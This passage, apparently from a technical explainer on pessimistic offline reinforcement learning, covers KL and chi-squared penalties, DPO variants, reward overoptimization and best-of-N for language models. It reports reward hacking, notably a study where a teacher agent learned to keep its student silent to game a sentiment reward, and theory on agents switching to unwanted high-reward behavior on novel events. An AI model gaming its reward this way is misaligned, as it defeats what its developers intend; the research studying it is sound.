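| Half-trained policy | 44 | 53 | 85 | 94 | 92 | 92 |
| Mixed record of earlier training | 15 | 27 | 102 | 66 | 77 | 48 |

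On the half-trained data, an agent trained with a reversed reward stayed up for 998 of 1,000 steps, although that reward should have taught it to fall over at once. The robot in the data stayed up for 457 steps on average.

Li and colleagues explain this by two causes that work together. The first is pessimism, which gives a very low value to anything outside the data. Suppose every recorded step earns −1. With γ at 0.99, staying in the data forever is then worth −100. If the learner values leaving the data at −200, it will stay, although it gains nothing by staying. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately maximizes the *recorded* reward while remaining within the support of the data over the long run. The proof covers MOPO and MOReL, among others, but does not address how hard it is to find such a policy. They call this tendency to stay within the data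 a survival instinct. Behavior cloning lacks it, because an action can be common in the data and still lead to a situation the data doesn't cover.

The second cause is how people collect data. A run of the hopping robot ends when the robot falls, so in the half-trained data a run's score is almost proportional to its length. The robot can stay within the data for 1,000 steps only by hopping well. In a small grid world with a key to reach and lava to avoid, the recorder cut runs short when they touched the lava, while a run that reached the key could stay there. Jin and colleagues' algorithm found the key with all three wrong rewards, but cloning did not.

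Li and colleagues call such data positively biased. They measure the bias by taking every policy that nearly solves the constrained problem for some wrong reward and finding how much the worst of them loses under the true reward. If the best policy produced all the data, this loss is zero, since a policy can stay within the data only by acting well. It follows that a pessimistic learner can succeed if either the rewards are right or the data have a positive bias, which they call double robustness.

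The results look stronger than they are because, before training on wrong rewards, Li and colleagues deleted the rows in which a robot falls, so that falling counted as leaving the data. On the random policy's data, this deletion raised ATAC's score with the *true* reward from 6 to 19, so much of the apparent advantage of wrong rewards on that data comes from the missing falls. The deletion also hurt some algorithms. CQL's score for the half-trained walking robot dropped from 81 to 2 with the true reward once the falls were gone, so the same drop with a zero reward need not reflect sensitivity to rewards.

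The other feature is that, for each dataset and kind of reward, Li and colleagues tried up to four degrees of pessimism and kept the one with the best true score. A learner without a correct reward would have no basis for this choice. The half-trained hopper results are probably too uniform for this tuning to explain them, but it may have raised the scores elsewhere.

The effect weakens or vanishes when the data lack the bias, as with the simulated cheetah, whose runs all last exactly 1,000 steps however well it runs. With half-trained cheetah data, CQL scored 57 with the true reward and about 43 with each wrong one, much like an imitator. On data that mixed half-trained and expert runs, it scored 75 with the true reward, 81 with zero rewards and 42 with reversed ones. On data from a random policy, it scored 31 with the true reward and −5 with the reversed one. The mixed data recorded during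 the hopping robot's training show the same weakness in a milder form, because they contain several ways to stay upright that can be distinguished only by the reward.

More varied data therefore raise the best result that a learner can reach with the right reward, but they also allow a wrong reward to do more damage. This qualifies the advice to collect data as diverse as possible. If a controller is trained with a badly chosen reward on data from a household that has never let the house fall below 15 degrees, it will probably keep the pipes from freezing, but it may still repeat the most wasteful nights on record.

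When trained with wrong rewards on fifteen robot-arm tasks, ATAC and a similar algorithm, PSPI, usually did about as well as cloning or better. Here too, the data's positive bias had a source outside the rewards, since Li and colleagues marked the task as over at the end of each successful run. They note that without these marks the data would generally have no positive bias.

By the same reasoning, deleting every unsafe row from the data should make a pessimistic learner avoid unsafe states without any special algorithm, provided that some safe policy remains in the data. Li and colleagues tried this with correct rewards on sixteen datasets of simulated vehicles. ATAC kept its safety cost within the limit on nine of them, PSPI on six, and the best specialized method for each dataset on seven. On the four circle-driving tasks, though, ATAC's cost was between 2.8 and 6 times the limit. The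 results come from three seeds, and Li and colleagues call them preliminary.

If the data is biased toward behavior the user doesn't want, a pessimistic learner may behave badly even with the right reward. Li and colleagues warn that such a learner can also absorb social prejudices from a dataset, and that relabeling the rewards does not easily remove them.

### What the recorder knew

Plentiful data can mislead a pessimistic learner if the people who made the record acted on something they didn't write down. Suppose the family has a wood stove and lights it on 30 percent of freezing nights, for reasons unrelated to the boiler. On those nights they turn the boiler down to setting 2, and on the others they use setting 6. The log records the boiler but not the stove. Over 1,000 nights it shows:

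| | Nights | Average reward | Lower bound | True value if used every night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting 2 | 300 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Setting 6 | 700 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Without the stove, setting 2 leaves the house cold and earns only 0.20, so its true value is 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.41. Setting 6 earns 0.60 on any night. The pessimistic controller still picks setting 2 because its lower bound is far higher. Another thousand nights of data would narrow the margin around setting 2's estimated value but leave the estimate wrong.

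The stove is what statisticians call a hidden confounder, an unrecorded variable that influences both the choice and the result. A patient's appearance is another, if a doctor gives a mild treatment to patients who look well and doesn't record how they look. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) uses a toy model in which an unrecorded variable affects both the action and the reward. According to *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (2023), offline methods often disregard this source of error, even though many ways of collecting data are prone to it.

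No analysis of the log alone can show whether setting 2 is better. *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (2022) shows that two worlds with different hidden variables can produce identical data if whoever chose the actions behaved differently in each. The log here would look the same if the house had no stove and the family chose between the settings at random, in which case setting 2 really would be better.

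A learner can still be pessimistic about missing rewards, such as those setting 2 would have earned on the other 700 nights. If those rewards could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, setting 2's true value lies between 0.27 and 0.97, ignoring sampling error. The same reasoning puts setting 6 between 0.42 and 0.72, so a learner that compares the lower ends picks setting 6. These ranges are very wide, however, and in other cases a learner using them would also reject good options.

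Steier describes a compromise called sensitivity analysis, in which the user states how strongly hidden variables could affect the results and gets a range of possible values. Suppose the user assumes that a setting's average reward on the nights without it would differ by at most 0.3 from its average on the nights with it. The lower ends of the ranges become 0.69 for setting 2 and 0.51 for setting 6. The true difference for setting 2 is 0.7, so the assumed bound is too small and the learner again makes the wrong choice. The user has to choose the bound from knowledge of the house. *Pessimism in the Face of Confounders* (2022) instead builds the uncertainty into the algorithm by computing margins for estimated functions that correct for the confounding.

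### The assumptions

A pessimistic learner's guarantee depends on four conditions, and the data can confirm none of them completely.

1. The policy acts in the world that produced the data. Given the recorded state and action, rewards and next states must follow the same probabilities after deployment as before. A hidden confounder violates this condition from the start, and a new boiler or a changed gas price can violate it later. Wide coverage doesn't help, because the rows then describe a different world.

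2. The stated uncertainty is valid. The margin must be at least as large as the error for every option the learner might pick, including those that nobody tried. Developers can test this on rows they hold back from training, but such rows cover only familiar actions. Margins that are too wide are safe but weaken the guarantee, which grows with the margin of the comparison policy.

3. The data contain a good policy. The learner can promise to do nearly as well as the best policy that the record covers, and if that policy is poor, so is the promise. A developer can count how often a proposed policy's actions appear in the log, but not whether a better one is missing from it.

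4. The rewards are sound, or the data have a benign bias. With neither, the learner reliably finds the recorded behavior that best serves the wrong goal. A reward that somebody measures, such as a gas bill, is easier to trust than one that is itself an estimate, as in the training of language models.

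## Keeping an assistant close to a reference model

Developers who train a language-model assistant to please its users usually also penalize it for departing from an earlier model, the *reference model*, from which the training started. This penalty resembles a behavior constraint, and the terms of offline reinforcement learning carry over to it. An assistant that serves customers of a web shop can stand next to the boiler controller:

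| Term | Boiler controller | Web shop's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| State | Temperatures and time | The prompt, the conversation so far and the results of tool calls |
| Action | A boiler setting | A message, or a tool call such as a refund |
| Behavior policy π_b | The family's habits | The reference model |
| Reward | Measured comfort and gas cost | Often the score of a reward model, a network that predicts which of two replies a person would prefer |

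The reference model is an imperfect stand-in for the behavior policy π_b. A log holds actions that somebody took, but the reference model gives a probability to any message in any conversation. In conversations unlike anything in its training data, those probabilities are extrapolations, like the candidate actions that BCQ's generative model produces in a new state. In preference training, though, the reference model often generated the replies that people compared, and then it is the actual behavior policy. The formulas below use π_b for the reference model.

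### Support when almost every message is new

Counting rows is enough to find the support of the boiler's data, but it doesn't work for an assistant, because almost every message an assistant writes is new. Suppose the reference model gives a probability of 0.5 to each token (the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time) in a 100-token reply. The whole reply then has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, although nothing in it is surprising. A threshold of 1 percent would rule out every reply of that length. Lowering the threshold to zero would rule out nothing, because a language model gives some probability to every possible text.

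Grouping replies by meaning would help, because "your refund is on its way" can be worded in thousands of ways. But somebody must decide which differences matter. For example, two refund calls that differ by one digit in the order number look nearly identical, but one of them refunds the wrong customer.

The likelihood of a reply is also a poor guide to how familiar its consequences are. A language model may give a high probability to a stock phrase in a situation absent from its training data, or to a sentence it has already written nine times. It may give a low probability to a correct answer in unusual words. A pessimistic learner needs an estimate of how much evidence there is about the result, but the probability only describes what text is likely to come next.

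Coverage is harder to achieve when an agent takes many steps. If the data cover each of 50 steps independently with probability 0.9, they cover all 50 only about 0.5 percent of the time. For an even chance of covering all 50, each step would need a probability of about 0.986. Real steps are not independent, so the true chance of covering them all could be higher than this calculation suggests.

A plan may be unfamiliar even if the data cover every step of it. Changing a delivery address, sending a replacement parcel and refunding the original order are all routine in a web shop, but together they are a common pattern of fraud. In the maze experiments, joining parts of different runs was the main advantage of offline learning over copying. It worked there because a robot's position and movement determine what its next action will do. But a refund's effect depends on what the assistant did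 earlier, so the state has to include the whole history, which is nearly always new.

### Language agents trained on logs

Despite these problems, researchers have applied offline learning to language agents, often because trials are expensive. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate software through its screens, calls offline training "often necessary" for such agents. Real applications run slowly, charge for access and can have irreversible side effects. The survey presents CQL as one answer to the overestimation that offline training causes.

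*Digi-Q* (2025) trains a Q-function for agents that control a phone, using a model that processes images and text. The function scores an action from a snapshot of the screen and can learn entirely from historical data. *Planning without Search* (2025) avoids part of the wording problem by scoring the agent's *thoughts* instead of its messages. In a persuasion task, for example, the thought might be to appeal to an organization's credibility, which many messages could express. The value function learns from runs by any earlier agent, which should include varied strategies, even incorrect ones. This fits the earlier finding that an offline learner can learn more from noisy data than from an expert's runs.

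Code is a convenient domain because running a program gives a fairly objective reward. *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* (2026) trains code models on CodeNet, a fixed collection of submitted programs with the recorded results of running them, so training doesn't require generating or testing new programs. The paper suggests that human-written code may count as the model's own behavior, since pretraining on human data makes the model approximate the people who wrote it. If so, the mismatch between the learner and its data is smaller than for a robot. The paper's full title still lists collapse among the method's features.

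*COBALT* (2026) reports that its method beats two online methods at writing code over several turns. A reference model generates whole runs, which the method cuts into partial ones. The model in training then continues each partial run by one step and receives a reward for that step. The states are therefore recorded, but the actions are new and get tested. This is good evidence that recorded runs can save computation, but not that pessimism works for language agents, because a program that the model overrates will fail its test.

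### The KL penalty

The usual constraint on an assistant is a penalty on its KL divergence from the reference model. For a given prompt, training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[r(a)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_b),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_b)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_b(a)}\right]$$

where a is a whole reply and r(a) is its reward. The coefficient β sets how much extra reward justifies a given departure. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, note that an early version went by the name "conservative fine-tuning". They show that the best policy under this objective is

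$$\pi(a)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_b(a)\,\exp\big(r(a)/\beta\big)$$

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the reference model writes a certain reply with probability 0.001, and the reward model scores this reply 1 and all others 0. At β = 1, the reply's probability rises to 0.27 percent. At β = 0.1, its odds grow by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and its probability reaches 96 percent.

The formula doesn't account for how much evidence supports the score, so the result is 96 percent whether people compared thousands of similar replies or none. Like CQL's penalty, the KL penalty is therefore conservative but not strictly pessimistic.

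The penalty also preserves variety in the model's replies. Korbak and colleagues note that maximizing reward alone would make the model give only its highest-scoring reply, even if the reward were perfect. In practice, the text becomes repetitive and less fluent. With the penalty, the reference model serves as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it, so the model keeps its variety. The penalty's success at this does not indicate that it also protects against a reward that is wrong.

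### The price of a rare reply

How well the penalty protects depends on what it charges for rare replies. Suppose training raises one reply's probability to 0.5 and shrinks all other replies in proportion. The table compares the KL divergence, in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), with the *chi-squared divergence*:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_b)=\sum_a\frac{\pi(a)^2}{\pi_b(a)}-1$$

| Probability under the reference model | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
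|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 1.6 | 24 |
| 0.001 | 2.8 | 249 |
| 0.000001 | 6.2 | 250,000 |

Making the reply a thousand times rarer, from 0.001 to one in a million, adds 3.5 nats of KL divergence but multiplies the chi-squared divergence by a thousand. The chi-squared divergence is the quantity d in the analysis of CQL.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that chi-squared is the right measure because it limits how much an error in the reward can grow. (They define it with an extra factor of 1/2, which makes the 249 in the table about 125.) Let C be 1 plus the chi-squared divergence in the table, which equals the average of π(a)/π_b(a) over the policy's own replies. This is a coverage coefficient, closely related to the C* of Rashidinejad and colleagues. If the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference model's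 replies is e, its average error on the new policy's replies is at most

$$\sqrt{C}\;e$$

Suppose the reward model overrates the reply with probability 0.001 by 0.63 and scores everything else correctly. Its root-mean-square error on the reference model's replies is 0.02, which looks excellent. Once training has raised the reply's probability to 0.5, the average error is 0.32, which equals the bound, √250 × 0.02. Huang and colleagues prove their version for differences between the rewards of two replies, and note that KL divergence lacks this property.

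### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang and colleagues build their method on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies without a separate reward model. DPO assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that somebody prefers reply a₊ to reply a₋ is σ(r(a₊) − r(a₋)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Solving the formula for the best KL-penalized policy for r gives

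$$r(a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_b(a)}+\text{constant}$$

The constant is the same for both replies to a prompt, so it cancels when one reply's reward is subtracted from the other's. DPO can therefore fit the policy directly by choosing the π whose implied rewards make the recorded preferences most likely.

Chi-squared preference optimization (χPO) replaces log z in this formula with z + log z, where z is the ratio π(a)/π_b(a). The added z corresponds to a chi-squared penalty. The logarithm is still needed because, with a chi-squared penalty alone, the best policy can give some replies zero probability, and the formula for their rewards then no longer holds. χPO also clips the difference between the two implied rewards to a fixed range.

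Take the earlier case again, with a reward of 1 for one reply, 0 for all others and β = 0.1. With unlimited data and a correct fit, the two methods would give that reply these probabilities:

| Reference model | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 99.99% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 99.96% | 72% |
| 1% | 99.6% | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 96% | 0.9% |

DPO makes the reply dominant in every row. χPO makes it dominant only if the reference model already writes it fairly often, and otherwise multiplies the reply's probability by less than ten. In the bottom row, χPO misses most of the benefit if the high score is correct, but avoids most of the harm if the score is an error.

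The guarantee has the form familiar from pessimistic learners. With n comparisons, and with β suited to the comparison policy π*, the loss relative to π* is with high probability at most of the order

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here R is the largest possible reward, V limits the differences between implied rewards, |Π| is the number of policies the model could represent, and δ is the allowed chance of failure. The coverage coefficient depends only on π*, whereas DPO's guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy the model could represent.

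The theorem assumes that the reference model wrote both replies in each pair, that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that the network can represent the best regularized policy. The factor e²ᴿ is about 22,000 at R = 5, and Huang and colleagues say that it appears in all earlier theory for this preference model. The suitable β depends on C, which is unknown, and they have no method for finding a suitable β from the data. If β is chosen without knowing C, the bound grows with C instead of its square root. If preferences can be circular, with X preferred to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, no algorithm can have a guarantee that depends only on the coverage of a single policy.

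Whether the bound is useful for language depends on the comparison policy. A policy that writes only the better half of the reference model's replies has C = 2, so the bound against it can be useful. A policy that always gives one particular 100-token reply can have C = 10³⁰. The theorem also covers only one reply per prompt, and Huang and colleagues leave sequences of decisions to future work. Over 50 steps, an agent that keeps to the better half of the messages at each step would have C = 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

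In an example adapted from the paper, a prompt has four possible replies. The reference model writes A half the time and D nearly half the time, while B and C each appear once in 2,000 replies. A is worth 0.5, B is worth 1, and C and D are worth 0. The learner knows all of this except whether B or C is the good one. In 14 percent of datasets with 1,000 comparisons, neither B nor C appears, so the learner can't tell which is good. If it then wrongly guesses C, DPO with β = 0.03 writes C almost every time and loses 0.50 compared with always writing A. χPO with the same β writes C about 0.8 percent of the time and loses 0.004. With β = 0.145, DPO would lose only 0.03 in this example, but Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate example in which no β solves the problem.

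DPO with the smaller β also lowers the probability of every reply in the data, including the preferred ones. Researchers have seen this in real training, and *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) traces it to training on a fixed set of replies. Part of DPO's loss is meant to act like a KL penalty, but it does so only while the training replies resemble those of the current policy. As the policy moves away from the data, that part begins to lower the probability of both preferred and rejected replies, and the probability shifts to replies that nobody rated.

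Nguyen and colleagues give more weight to recorded pairs that the current policy is likely to generate, and they cap the weights. They report less deterioration, especially when β is small. But weighting can't add missing replies to the data, and their proof assumes that both policies can generate the same replies. They also cite experiments in which neither coverage nor data quality convincingly explained why offline preference training does worse than online training, so coverage may be only part of the problem.

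Huang and colleagues tested χPO on summarizing posts, with a small model of about a billion parameters. GPT-4o compared the summaries with a baseline, and the table gives the share it preferred, averaged over three seeds:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
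| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting, in the first row, the difference is within the noise. χPO is more tolerant of a bad choice of β or too much training, which matters because nobody can determine the right β from the data. Its score still dropped to 48 percent after four passes at the larger β, and Huang and colleagues call these experiments preliminary. *SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to preference labels that are corrupted or have been altered to protect privacy, by replacing its logarithmic loss with a squared one.

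### Imitators that leave room for the unexpected

The reference model matters for safety because it imitates people the developers trust. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that staying close to the imitator does not guarantee staying close to those people. Suppose the shop's staff never pay a refund without an order number, but the reference model does so with probability 0.001. The model is still an excellent imitator, since the staff's KL divergence from it is only 0.001 nats. An assistant that also pays such refunds with probability 0.001 has zero divergence from the reference model but infinite divergence from the staff, because it sometimes does what they never do.

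Cohen and colleagues prove that this gap can persist even for an ideal imitator, Solomonoff induction. This method considers every computer program that could have produced the record of the staff's behavior. It gives a program of L bits a starting weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so shorter programs start with more weight, and then shifts weight toward the programs that predicted the record well.

Their Theorem 1 applies when something happens for the first time, such as the shop's first order from Greenland. From then on, some policy earns nearly the highest achievable reward while its total KL divergence from the imitator stays small. The limit on the divergence is a constant plus a term that depends on how many bits it takes to describe the event, the reward function and a number that sets the target level of reward. This limit is the same however long the policy acts and however well the staff behaved.

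The proof pairs each program that imitates the staff with a second program that behaves identically until the first order from Greenland arrives, then searches for a high-reward policy and follows it. If the added code takes k bits, the second program starts with at least 2⁻ᵏ of the first one's weight. Both make the same predictions until the order arrives, so no amount of earlier data can distinguish them. When it arrives, the imitator must still assign a probability of roughly 2⁻ᵏ to switching to the high-reward policy.

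An optimizer can make that unlikely switch certain. If k were 20, the switch would have a probability of about one in a million, and making it certain would add about 14 nats to the KL divergence from the reference model. The switch adds this amount only once, however many steps follow. This matters if the reward is imperfect and the highest rewards come from behavior that nobody wants, which is the situation Cohen and colleagues have in mind.

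More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have yet to happen, and it does so extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The switch has a chi-squared divergence of about a million, compared with a KL divergence of 14 nats, but chi-squared divergence is also far larger for ordinary improvement. An assistant that chooses from the better half of the reference model's messages for 50 steps has a KL divergence of 35 nats and a chi-squared divergence of about 10¹⁵. Both values are higher than those for the switch, so a limit on the total that allows the useful behavior also allows the switch. Cohen and colleagues also considered total variation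 distance, the largest difference in probability that two policies give to any set of outcomes. It does worse, because an optimizer under that limit adds probability only to reward-maximizing actions, even if the reference policy is the trusted one itself.

### The silent teacher

To test whether something similar happens in a real model, Cohen and colleagues trained Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model, to play a teacher in a conversation. Mixtral without this training played the student and also served as the reference model. After each student reply, the teacher received a reward between 0 and 1, based on how positive a separate sentiment model rated the reply. Each episode lasted 256 tokens. The reward is a plausible measure of how well an ordinary lesson is going, but nobody would want a teacher to maximize it.

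An ordinary KL penalty proved hard to tune because either the agent found a strategy whose reward outweighed the penalty, or the penalty stopped it from learning anything. Cohen and colleagues therefore built the constraint into the policy as a fixed KL budget for the whole episode, either 10 or 20 nats. A budget of 10 nats lets the agent always do something that the reference model does once in 22,000 episodes, and 20 nats lets it always do something that the reference model does once in 485 million.

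The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and empty turns are so short that many fit into an episode. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher used much of it in the first few turns to establish the silence. After that, the reference model predicted more silence, so each further empty turn used almost none of the budget. This teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. With 10 nats, the teacher used nearly its whole budget on the same strategy but couldn't always keep the student silent.

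GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts to judge which showed the better teacher. It rated the untrained model above the 10-nat agent in 85 percent of comparisons and above the 20-nat agent in 89 percent, and it rated the 10-nat agent above the 20-nat agent in 82 percent. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If they are right, the 10-nat agent was further from real teachers than from the model that imitates them.

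When episodes were longer but the total divergence budget stayed the same, the 10-nat agent produced empty turns about as often as in shorter episodes, and the 20-nat agent produced them more often, even though the average divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should monitor the total divergence instead of the average per token.

The evidence comes from three runs with the larger budget and four with the smaller, all on one task with an easily exploited reward. The results exclude one of the four smaller-budget runs because its agent learned to earn much less reward than the others, so they describe only agents that optimized well.

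Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that both the model and the training were too weak to test the theorem directly. The proof requires a strategy that is simple because it earns a high reward. Silence is simple for other reasons, so that step remains untested. The theorem also concerns an idealized imitator that no computer can run. They still expect the problem to matter more as real models become more careful and open-minded predictors, since such predictors rule out less. They could not test their proposed remedy, an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, because it has no practical version yet.

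## Pessimistic reward scores for language models

A pessimistic method lowers the reward model's score for a reply when there is little evidence to support it, whereas a KL penalty leaves the scores unadjusted. The lower scores are meant to limit *reward overoptimization*, in which training keeps raising the learned score after true quality has stopped rising with it.

### How true quality rises and falls

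Measuring the effect requires knowing the true quality of many replies, and human ratings on that scale are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of replies. They trained smaller proxy models on these labels, then optimized against each proxy using reinforcement learning and, separately, *best-of-N* sampling, which draws N replies from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

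With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constants a and b depend on the method and on the proxy. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. For best-of-N, the peak is at d = a/(2b), and the gain returns to zero at twice that d, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the gain returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data with N up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

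Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly beat chance. A KL penalty didn't raise the gold score at a given divergence, so it worked like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

The optimizer's curse in its mild form can't explain the fall in true quality. Suppose a proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Replies that score 4 points above the mean are then, on average, 2 points above it in true quality, and those that score 6 above are 3 above. The score exaggerates the improvement, but a higher score still means a better reply on average. Quality falls only if the errors have a heavier tail or grow in the kind of reply the optimizer selects.

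Methods without a separate reward model also overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning curve to methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's preferences instead of the gold score. The curve's error is half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but about the same as that of a quadratic in d.

### What more comparisons buy

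Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one and test it with current models. They treat replies as independent draws from a normal distribution of true quality with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the gain over the reference model is then at most

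$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where p is the share of all replies that suit a given prompt. The second limit has a simple origin. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, the learner knows nothing about any others, and the best of n normal draws is on average no more than σ√(2 ln n) above the mean. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this ceiling from 3.8σ to 5.2σ, so 500 times the data buys 37 percent more. It follows that the KL budget should grow only with the logarithm of the data.

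Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label replies to 1,000 prompts, and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the labels. They then applied best-of-N, with N up to 8,192, to 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gain, compared with 99.0 percent for log M and 57 percent for M. The first two fits are therefore indistinguishable for that proxy. For the larger proxies, √(log M) fit better than log M when labels were free of noise. The pattern also held when labels were noisy enough to reverse a third of the preferences.

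These are peak gains, and Aouad and colleagues found each peak by looking at the gold score. A developer with only the proxy can't tell where the peak is.

### Ensembles of reward models

One response is to train several reward models and trust a score only as far as they agree, much as SAC-N does with value estimates in control tasks. Suppose a customer asks the web shop's assistant where a parcel is, and three reward models score three possible replies:

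| Reply | Scores | Mean | Lowest | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the tracking status | 0.70, 0.72, 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Promises delivery today, without grounds | 0.95, 0.95, 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Gives the status after five paragraphs of shop policy | 0.85, 0.88, 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.50 |

The empty promise has a higher mean score than the honest answer, but its lowest score is lower. The third reply beats both on each measure. All three models learned from comparisons in which people tended to prefer longer answers, and they give length too much weight.

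*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports that using several reward models reduces the problem. *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reports that some of it remains. An ensemble may achieve little when its models share most of their error. For example, if each model's error has a shared part with standard deviation 0.3 and an independent part with standard deviation 0.1, a single model's error has a standard deviation of 0.316, and averaging infinitely many models only reduces it to 0.3. The models' disagreement doesn't reveal the shared part.

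Length is a plausible example of such a shared error. The 2024 study of direct alignment methods found that smaller models extrapolate more strongly on simple features such as length. Correcting for length in the training objective didn't prevent overoptimization in that study and may have made it worse.

### Training against the least favorable reward

An ensemble covers only the few reward models that training produced. Adversarial reward estimation searches for the reward model that makes the new policy look worst, among all those that fit the comparisons reasonably well. ATAC does something similar with value functions.

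Comparisons reveal only differences between rewards, so the search needs a baseline. Let μ be a distribution of trusted replies, such as the preferred ones in the data, and let L(r) measure how badly a reward r fits the comparisons. The search minimizes

$$L(r)+w\Big(\max_\pi\big\{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_b)\big\}-\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[r]\Big)$$

The term in large brackets is the best policy's advantage over the baseline, and the weight w sets how strongly the search favors rewards that make this advantage small. A reward that gives very high scores to replies outside the data is therefore chosen only if it fits the data much better than the alternatives.

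This game between two networks reduces to DPO with an imitation term added, provided that the learner may choose the reward before the policy instead of after it. For a given r, the maximum equals the constant in DPO's formula for the reward. Substituting that formula into the bracket cancels the constant and leaves −β times the average of log π(a) over the trusted replies, which is the ordinary loss for imitating those replies, plus a term that training doesn't change. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) state this equivalence in the subtitle of *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, where they call the imitation loss "implicitly an adversarial regularizer".

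The added term counteracts DPO's tendency to lower the probability of recorded replies. Each tenfold drop in the probability of a trusted reply adds 2.3wβ to that reply's loss. But the search for the least favorable reward covers only rewards that the network can represent and that fit the data, so if all of those overrate long replies, the one it selects will too.

### Pessimism while answering

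A developer can also leave the language model unchanged and be pessimistic only when choosing among its replies. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, begin with why best-of-N goes wrong. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference model's replies, and C the coverage coefficient of the policy one would like to match. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the loss relative to that policy is at most

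$$\frac{C}{N}+\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$$

The first term falls as N grows because more samples make it more likely that a good reply is among them. The second term grows because the reward model can have a small average error and still be very wrong about rare replies. If ε is 0.01, the reward model could give full marks to worthless replies that turn up once in 10,000 samples and score everything else correctly. Best-of-10,000 would then draw at least one of these worthless replies 63 percent of the time. Huang and colleagues prove that this growth does occur in the worst case.

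With C = 16 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.26 at N = 100, falls to 0.22 near N = 217, and rises to 1 at N = 10,000, where it gives no guarantee. N controls both how widely the method searches and how much it relies on the scores.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two. It aims to return each reply with probability

$$\pi(a)=\pi_b(a)\cdot\max\Big\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(a)-\lambda}{\beta}\Big\}$$

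where r̂ is the reward model's score. This is the best policy under a chi-squared penalty with weight β. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Draw N replies from the reference model and score them.
2. Find the threshold λ at which the factor max{0, (r̂ − λ)/β} averages 1 over these replies.
3. Go through sampled replies in order and accept each with a probability proportional to its factor. Return the first one accepted.

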